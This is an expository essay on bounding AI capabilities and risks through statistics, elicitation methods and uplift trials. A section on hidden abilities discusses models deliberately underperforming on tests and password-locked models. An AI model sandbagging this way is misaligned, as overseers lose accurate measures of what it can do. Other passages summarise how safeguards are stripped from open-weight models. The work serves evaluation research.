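Capture-recapture comes from the study of wildlife. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. For flaws, the two catches are the findings of two teams that work separately. Suppose team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. Team B has found 6 of team A's 20, or 30 per cent. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 15 findings are 30 per cent of the total:

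$$\hat N = \frac{20 \times 15}{6} = 50$$

The teams know of 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 flaws, so the estimate is that 21 remain.

The calculation assumes that a flaw team A has found is no easier for team B to find than any other. Suppose the software really has 100 flaws, 50 of which need a kind of expertise that neither team has. Of the 50 they can see, team A finds 40 per cent and team B finds 30 per cent, independently. Team A then finds 20, team B finds 15, and on average they share 6. These are exactly the figures in the first example, so the estimate is again 50, half the true number. In general, if team A finds a flaw with probability $p_A$ and team B with probability $p_B$, the estimate comes out near

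$$\hat N \approx N \times \frac{\text{average}(p_A)\times\text{average}(p_B)}{\text{average}(p_A\, p_B)}$$

If both teams find the same flaws easy, the bottom of the fraction is too large and the estimate is too low. Teams with opposite specialities would make the estimate too high, but this seems less common, because security testers often share training and tools, and some flaws are easier for everybody to find.

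AI models are especially likely to come up with the same ideas as each other. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects fixed over 18 months, then had AI agents search the code from before the fixes. The best run found 20.8 per cent of these bugs. Most of the agents' other findings were real too, as a panel of models tried to reproduce them and confirmed 84 per cent. The agents reported more faults in local details, such as wrong arithmetic, whereas maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs. Even among bugs of the same type, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

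The estimated number of bugs depends heavily on which searches are compared. The best run reported 8,285 findings. If 85 per cent were valid, the average across the models, and the run found a fifth of all bugs, the 20 projects contained roughly 34,000 bugs. That figure is probably too high, because agents and maintainers look for different things. But comparing two runs of the same model would give a total several times smaller for the same code.

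Even models from different companies can miss the same flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a security flaw. The best four models each missed about a quarter of the flaws. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed only about one of the same flaws, but all eight missed 23.

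### How often different people find the same flaw

Governments that keep software flaws secret want to know how soon somebody else will find them, so researchers have also measured how often human searchers find the same flaws. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. According to CyberScoop, RAND estimated a 5.7 per cent chance per year that somebody else would find and disclose a given flaw.

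Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often a second party reported the same serious flaw in Chrome, Firefox, Android or the encryption library OpenSSL, and found a higher rate than RAND had. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 had a second report. They doubted RAND's finding that less than 1 per cent of the flaws it studied resurfaced within 90 days, because their own three-month figures were 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 20.2 per cent for Android.

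In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted that some of the "duplicates" in the first version of their paper came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting a flaw repeatedly. They also withdrew a suggestion, made in the July 2017 abstract by Herr, Schneier and Morris, that rediscovery of flaws known to the National Security Agency might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The figures above come from the corrected version.

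*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) later analysed more than 31,000 reports on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome.

| Study | Flaws | Share that others found again |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Private collection of zero-days | 5.7% in a year |
| Herr and colleagues | Serious flaws in four products | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% (OpenSSL) to 21.9% (Android) |
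| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium | 8.6% in public versions, 4.3% in test versions |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox | 9.3% in public versions, 12.4% in test versions |

RAND and the Harvard group disagree partly because they compared different people's findings. Herr, of the Harvard group, told CyberScoop that RAND had asked a different question, about how long a zero-day stays secret. The flaws RAND studied came from a specialist group and probably resembled a powerful state's collection, and RAND checked how many of them the rest of the world had disclosed. Herr and colleagues compared the findings of anyone who reported a flaw with those of anyone else who did.

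RAND's comparison is closer to the situation of a tester facing a stronger adversary. If its figure is right, a year of searching by everyone else exposed fewer than 6 in 100 of the flaws in the collection. The public's failure to find a flaw would then be weak evidence that a specialist group had none. The figure may be too low because it leaves out people who found a flaw and kept quiet. Outsiders also can't check the data. The Harvard count misses some repeat finds too, because people usually stop reporting a flaw once a repair is public. But some of the second reports weren't independent, because researchers look where others are finding flaws.

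Duplicate bug reports have become much more common with AI tools. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who says that the Linux kernel's security list now gets them every day, which "never happened before". In May, the creator of Linux blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that Samba, a file-sharing program, gets more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. But another contributor to the same piece had sent about a dozen reports to one major project without hearing of a duplicate.

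Much of the overlap in a figure like Samba's may come from people running the same few models, so putting that figure into the capture-recapture formula wouldn't show that the software is nearly clean. An adversary with a different model or method could still find many more flaws. Atefi and colleagues found significant differences between the kinds of flaw that outside bug hunters report, those that companies' own teams find and those that attackers use.

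### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three counts every refusal as a zero, which discards information, because a model that refuses a request once might still answer it one time in ten thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

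The forecast then works in three steps. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the tiny values. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi_n + b$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one request in $n$ exceeds. Finally they extend the line to a much larger $n$, to estimate how dangerous the worst of, say, 100,000 requests will be. The line is justified by extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and one of the three gives a line like this.

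When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent were. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The researchers also used the forecasts to decide whether a red team should spend its budget on many prompts from a cheap attacker model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that was more often better.

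This improves on counting zeros, but it fits a line to only ten points, and the result depends on which requests are in the test. The experiments also reached at most a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models handle billions of requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to steer samples towards rare behaviour through the model's internal activity, which could supply more accurate elicitation probabilities for the fit.

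The forecasts also assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and note that real adversaries may change their requests in response to the model.

### The adversary's attempts are not a sample of the testers'

All of these methods share that assumption in some form, and it does not hold against a stronger adversary. Suppose one kind of request always defeats the model, but only one in 10,000 of the testers' requests is of that kind. A test of 520 requests will miss it about 95 per cent of the time. When it does, the rule of three will correctly put the testers' failure rate below 0.57 per cent, but an adversary who knows the trick will succeed every time. Kaur argues more generally that without some assumption linking the test to actual use, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure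 rate in use.

Kaur tried to measure the link by comparing two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 requests from real users. The harmful prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' requests. But most of those users weren't attacking anything, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with instead.

A small experiment in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) shows that an upper limit estimated from one attacker's failures can be well below another attacker's success rate. Three AI models each made three attempts to find each of six known bugs. Kimi K2 failed in all 18 of its attempts. If those attempts were independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is about 15 per cent, which may well be right for Kimi K2. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts on the same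 bugs, or 28 per cent.

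## How much more can a model do when testers try harder?

Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5 are different models, so it isn't surprising that one found bugs the other missed. But the same model can fail a test one week and pass it the next because testers gave it a better tool or more time.

The elicitation gap measures this. Let $s(e)$ be a model's score when somebody uses it in a particular way $e$, meaning a particular combination of prompt, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and further training. Let $T$ be the ways the testers tried and $A$ the ways open to the adversary. The gap is

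$$G = \max_{e \in A} s(e) - \max_{e \in T} s(e)$$

By the same reasoning as in the argument from subsets, the elicitation gap can be negative only if the testers could do something the adversary can't, such as retrain the model. The gap also varies by adversary, because a teenager and an intelligence service can use the same model in very different ways.

### Prompts, tools and software

Rewording a prompt is the easiest change, and any user can make it. Changing the scaffold, the software around the model, takes more work but can have a very large effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, tested the model in September 2026 with two kinds of scaffold. The standard scaffold carries forward notes that the model selects.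 The adapted one preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 100 per cent with an adapted scaffold. With the standard scaffold it scored 70.3 per cent, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

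| | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Moving to the newer model raised the best standard score by about 8 points, while switching from the standard scaffold to the adapted one raised the scores in the table by about 30 to 60 points. The adapted scaffold also cost less to run. At maximum effort, testing GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 with the adapted scaffold and about $26,000 with the standard one. A tester who had run only the standard scaffold at medium effort would have reported that the model failed most of the test.

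Results also depend on what access testers give the model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports on tests of Claude Mythos Preview by XBOW, an offensive security firm. The model did worse without a running copy of the software than without the source code, even when the flaw lay purely in the code. A red team that gave the model only the code would have underestimated what it could do.

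### Computing power for each attempt

Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, so a limit on tokens limits how long a model can work. This limit matters in "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, three of which it completed. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

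AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model has completed the range on a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, it would have seen no model complete the range.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved at another point in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. Ten runs is a small sample, and if the two versions were equally good, their nine successes in twenty combined runs would still split at least this far in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer version probably is better, because it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier one had never completed that range. This improvement isn't part of the elicitation gap, because the model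 itself had changed. A test result can therefore go out of date even when the product name stays the same.

Extra tokens may help the newer version less. Its average progress on The Last Ones had almost levelled off before 100 million tokens, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. A better scaffold might still help it get further.

The range was easier to attack than many real networks because it had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it was given network access. For a company with a good monitoring team, the result could understate the model's abilities, since it might do better with more elicitation, but could also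 overstate them, since it might do worse against active defenders. Nobody knows whether these errors roughly cancel out.

How much a bigger budget helps depends heavily on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured the average gain for six models when the budget rose from the top of the usual range to a much higher limit:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (percentage points) |
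|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Raising the HealthBench budget more than six hundredfold brought almost no gain, so testers can't correct for a small budget by multiplying every score by the same factor. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and this includes hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8 per cent of the hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added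 roughly the same number of points to the success rate.

An ordinary criminal could easily afford these budgets. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing is expensive because AISI has to run many tasks several times each, but an attacker may care about only one target.

AISI sometimes deliberately tests models with a small token budget. It tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. To calculate it, AISI uses a simple scaffold and allows 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The small budget is sensible for comparing models over the years, but it gives much too low an estimate of danger. With 50 million tokens, the horizon of the leading models rises from about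 2 hours to about 14, and the estimated rate of progress rises by around 60 per cent because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

### More attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs in its first test on The Last Ones. At a 30 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97 per cent, so an attacker who needed only one success would nearly always get it. But the 30 per cent is a rough estimate from ten runs. If the true rate were 7 per cent, which those runs don't quite rule out, ten attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time.

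The bigger problem is the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of a set of tasks because it always solves three in ten and never solves the other seven. Its score stays at 30 per cent even after ten attempts at each task. Real sets of tasks usually fall between this case and one where every task is equally hard. Whenever some tasks are harder than others, using the average success rate in the formula overestimates the score from repeated attempts.

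The formula can also give too low an estimate, because an attacker may learn from each failure. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit their answers added 9 points without feedback on whether they were right, and 25 points with it. Attackers on a computer network often get this feedback automatically, since they can see whether they are in. But each attempt also gives the defenders another chance to notice them. After nine failures, a campaign against a real company might well be over, whereas testers can start another run on The Last Ones.

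Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, adjusted the formula for attempts that resemble each other:

$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, ten attempts count as about three, and the 97 per cent in the example falls to 68 per cent. The researchers fitted the curve to a model's results on professional-level hacking puzzles and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. They thought a well-resourced group searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

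If the total budget is fixed, more attempts mean shorter ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. The ten short runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 per cent, but on FrontierMath only from 63 to 65. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with the short runs. Testers who want to find a model's best performance may have to try both one long run and several short ones.

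### Refusals and further training

A model that refuses every question scores zero, however much it knows. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and alter its parameters, and an adversary may be able to remove the refusals. A test of the released version can therefore badly underestimate what the model can do.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models from two open families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with and without their safeguards. They multiplied two measurements, the share of dangerous requests a model complied with and its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related subjects. For the Llama models, tested on biology, the results were roughly these:

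| | Safeguards in place | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with dangerous requests | Usually under 5% | Up to 95% |
| Accuracy, smallest model (1 billion parameters) | About 55% | About the same |
| Accuracy, largest model (405 billion parameters) | About 85% | About the same |

With safeguards in place, the product stayed below 0.05 for all but one of the Llama models. Without them, it rose with model size because larger models knew more, so the gap between the two versions grew. A developer who tested only the safeguarded versions would have seen almost no change from the smallest model to the largest, even as the version an adversary could make became more capable.

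The product is a crude measure. A model that knew nothing would get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so it could score about 0.24 if it complied with 95 per cent of requests. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a model may also be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used as stand-ins. Their models had fairly simple safeguards, so models built to resist tampering might show a smaller gap.

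Removing a model's refusals only exposes capabilities it already has. Before OpenAI released the larger of its two gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company also retrained copies of it to try to make them as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

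In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Training made little difference in hacking, where the released model had never refused the tasks. On five simulated networks, every version scored zero without hints. Other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points.

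Overall, the retrained copies did no better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of danger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level either. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released version would have been, since few adversaries could match OpenAI's training methods. It is still a lower bound on the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds basic, and that adding back material the company had filtered out of the original training might have helped more. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what an adversary could do with those. Part of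 the case for release was that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, and this error overstated how much it added, which was safer than understating it.

### Abilities that a model hides

The methods so far assume that the model is trying to do well. But a model may deliberately do worse than it can, perhaps because it recognises a test and a low score would serve some aim it picked up in training. A bad result then reveals little about its ability, and giving it more tokens or more attempts may not help.

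Positive controls can show which methods work in such a case. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained models to hide an ability unless given a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Some models had an ordinary password lock, and others had a new kind that was harder to get past.

On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs) did not. On coding tasks, only further training recovered the ability from the models with the new lock. Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommend further training wherever testers can use it. Outside red teams often can't train the model because they reach it only through the developer's interface, so they may mistake a hidden ability for a missing one.

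A password lock is a fairly simple form of hiding. The models in these experiments had learned to respond to a password and were not devising their own ways to mislead testers. A method that failed on them would probably be unreliable against a model that was devising its own ways, and even a method that worked on them might fail against such a model.

### Published studies of older models

People who don't run tests depend on published results, which lag behind the best available models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and appeared between January 2022 and April 2026. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing, on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.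 The lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

The headline figure may be too high. Most papers don't report when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may be too late, or researchers who report dates carefully may also tend to choose better models.

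Part of this lag comes from testing an old or cheap model and part from testing it badly. Only 21 per cent of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half the papers drew conclusions about "AI" in general in their abstracts. When an abstract reports that "AI" failed at a task, the model tested may have been a small one from two years ago, with no tools and its reasoning turned off.

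Small shortfalls can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example in which nine settings each let a model keep 90 per cent of its performance. If the losses are independent, the model keeps only 39 per cent overall. In practice the settings interact, and a good choice of one can make up for a bad choice of another. The researchers didn't rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a current model and better elicitation.

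### Results that are too high

A measured result can also be too high, in which case it isn't a lower bound. This can happen if the model has already seen the answers. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items to the models in a year. Developers may train later models on those items.

Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 hacking puzzles, but had seen solutions to 12 of those 20 in training. It solved 8 of the other 38, and that 21 per cent is the better guide to how it would do against a new target. Its overall score of 40 per cent still fairly describes what it can do on those 50 puzzles, which would matter if an adversary were attacking systems with the same published flaws. A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. Wallace and colleagues blocked the websites that held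 solutions to their puzzles and saw no cheating.

Faulty scoring can also lead testers to report an attack that doesn't work, and the risk grows as they make more attempts to close the elicitation gap. If an automated judge wrongly passes one failed attempt in a hundred, the chance of at least one false success in a hundred failed attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent, by the same formula as for real successes. Testers can fix this with fairly little work, because they need to check only the successes, and there are usually few of them.

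A correct score can also assume help that a real user wouldn't have. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counted a run as a success if any of the model's submissions was right, even when neither the model nor anyone using it could have known which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most of the tests. The effect was largest for the medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Somebody breaking into a computer can usually tell which attempt worked, but a novice asking for scientific advice may not know which of five answers is right, so the best of the five is not a lower bound on what that novice could do with the model.

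## What do studies of AI help for novices bound?

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and how well a control group does it without one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word suggests improvement, which the evidence doesn't always support. In one large laboratory trial, slightly fewer people finished the main tasks with AI models than without them.

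### Who takes part and what they may use

Many of these studies recruit novices, because a model that could replace years of training would make dangerous abilities available to many more people. Researchers define novices differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) admitted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) mostly sought people who had passed a college course in a relevant subject but had not finished a degree in it. Neither study covers trained scientists.

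The control group usually has the internet but no AI models. This is hard to enforce now that search engines include AI answers in their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, yet 4 of the 76 people in their control group still reported using AI occasionally. They also blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask a more experienced friend for help. This makes the effect of AI easier to isolate, but a real adversary may have such a friend.

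Researchers can score answers to questions, written plans or the physical results of laboratory work. The graders should not know which participants had the model. Answers and plans take fewer resources to score than laboratory work, and researchers cannot ethically have participants go beyond planning an actual attack.

### Two lower bounds do not make a third

Let $t$ be the success rate an adversary could reach with the model and $c$ the rate the same adversary could reach without it. The uplift is

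$$u = t - c$$

Suppose the participants in a trial are weaker than the adversary, so that each group's result is a true lower bound. The difference between the two results can still be wrong in either direction, as these invented figures show:

| | With the model | Without the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| The adversary it stands for | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
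| Second trial | 25% | 15% | 10 points |
| The adversary it stands for | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The first adversary knows an expert who will answer questions. The trial forbade such help, so its control group did much worse than this adversary would have done without the model, and the measured uplift is three times this adversary's true uplift. The second adversary has spent months learning to get good work out of AI models, while the participants had one afternoon of training, so the measured uplift is only a quarter of the true figure.

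A lower bound on uplift requires a lower bound on $t$ and an upper bound on $c$. If $t$ is at least 45 per cent and $c$ is at most 20 per cent, the uplift is at least 25 percentage points. But a control group that does badly doesn't provide an upper bound on what an adversary could do without the model.

The argument from subsets also fails for uplift, because how much a model helps novices sets no bound on how much it helps experts. Suppose a model raises a novice's success rate from 10 to 40 per cent and an expert's from 80 to 90. The expert does better both with and without the model but gains only 10 points to the novice's 30. In other tasks the expert might gain more, because novices may not recognise good advice. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that researchers start piloting new study designs for experts now.

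Who agrees to take part can also distort the result. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that AI tools had slowed experienced software developers by 20 per cent in early 2025. It started a second experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These are probably the people AI helps most, so the researchers think their new estimate of the speed-up is too low. Biology trials could have the same problem if fewer students are willing to spend weeks without AI.

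### Plans that nobody carries out

Two studies from 2024 were for some time the main public evidence on biological uplift, and both scored written work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recounts that OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 improved the accuracy of their answers slightly at most, by an amount that was not statistically significant. The RAND Corporation had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with language models and some without, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND's p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. But with 15 teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect, and its models dated from the summer of 2023.

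Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger study of this kind on an unreleased model. They divided 527 participants among four fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In each field, one group planned with the model from the start, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it and then revised the plan with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which the model had influenced.

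The researchers reported "material uplift" only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological field met both conditions. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The negative finding for biology does not set an upper bound on uplift there. A gain of 9 per cent of the scale would not have counted, even if it were certain. Requiring significance in two separate comparisons also makes a real gain easier to miss. This rule is reasonable for avoiding false alarms, but less so when the main worry is overlooking a danger.

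The study is good evidence that a model's performance differs from the uplift it provides. Experts rated 19 to 69 per cent of the model's instruction, depending on the field, as equal to an expert's or better, yet the researchers found material uplift in only one field. Presumably the control groups could often find information that was nearly as useful, or the participants with the model didn't make full use of what they got.

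All the scores for likely success are predictions, because nobody carried out the plans. In Si and colleagues' study, ratings of written research ideas poorly predicted the results of carrying them out, and there is no reason to assume attack plans are easier to judge.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran a trial in which participants had to do the physical work. In summer 2025, Hong and colleagues there gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The novices worked on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

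The study randomly assigned 76 people to a control group with internet access and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five in the control group (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

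If we take the control group's 6.6 per cent success rate as exact, the low end of that interval, a ratio of 0.24, would mean that the models cut the rate to 1.6 per cent. The high end, 2.62, would mean that they raised it to 17.3 per cent. The data are compatible with either, so they don't show that the models were useless.

The trial had little power to detect a difference because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for much higher rates, and so had the people who forecast the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The rates for the three central tasks were:

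| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Survey forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Useful help could have gone unnoticed. Suppose someone without a model has a 40 per cent chance of completing each of three tasks, and a model raises this to 50 per cent. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.4 to 12.5 per cent. This nearly doubles the number of people who finish, but in groups of this size that means about ten people instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36 per cent of the time.

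The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI help made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect was positive. Participants with AI also got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of them completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend, which seems fair. But the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test fixed in advance.

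The upper end of that interval only partly provides the upper bound that owners and regulators want. If it holds, AI help of this sort probably doesn't make success more than 2.62 times as likely, on average, for novices doing tasks like these with models from mid-2025. Some individuals may have gained far more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because people may build easier interfaces or laboratory tools around the models.

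The trial also set a lower bound on what novices can do, with or without AI. Nine novices completed the central tasks within eight weeks, five of them without AI, so at least some people with almost no experience can complete these tasks in a laboratory that someone else has equipped. The bound doesn't cover someone working alone from scratch, because the novices didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some of the work.

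Novices with both AI and the internet can do worse than novices with only the internet, even though they could ignore the models. This is because a novice who gets confident but wrong advice often can't tell that the internet would have been a better guide.

### Bad advice and unpractised hands

When the trial came out, some people took the result to confirm that biology depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Others thought the models of 2025 hadn't been good enough. Which explanation is right affects how long the result will stay useful. If the novices were held back by bad advice, better models would soon fix that, but they would help much less if the novices lacked manual skill.

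*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It focused on one of the central tasks, which began with planning at a computer, where a model should be most useful, and continued at the bench. This was the only task that fewer people completed with AI than without it.

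In the original analysis, 56 participants with AI had asked for the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on stage. But many of the 56 had asked for several alternatives at once, including wrong ones, and their notebooks showed which they had used. Only 29 had reached the bench with a workable plan, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56).

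Rodriguez and colleagues call 41 per cent an upper bound. People who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might have done worse even with a correct plan. The figures also cover only the participants with AI, so they don't provide a new estimate of uplift. They do show that a good part of the failure happened before manual skill mattered.

Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and they cope better with badly written prompts. If 2026 models had given a workable plan to all 60 people who asked for materials, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That is probably too optimistic for the reason just given, but it shows how quickly a result about one generation of models can go out of date. A trial with newer models could find more uplift, but nobody can use old notebooks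 to estimate how much.

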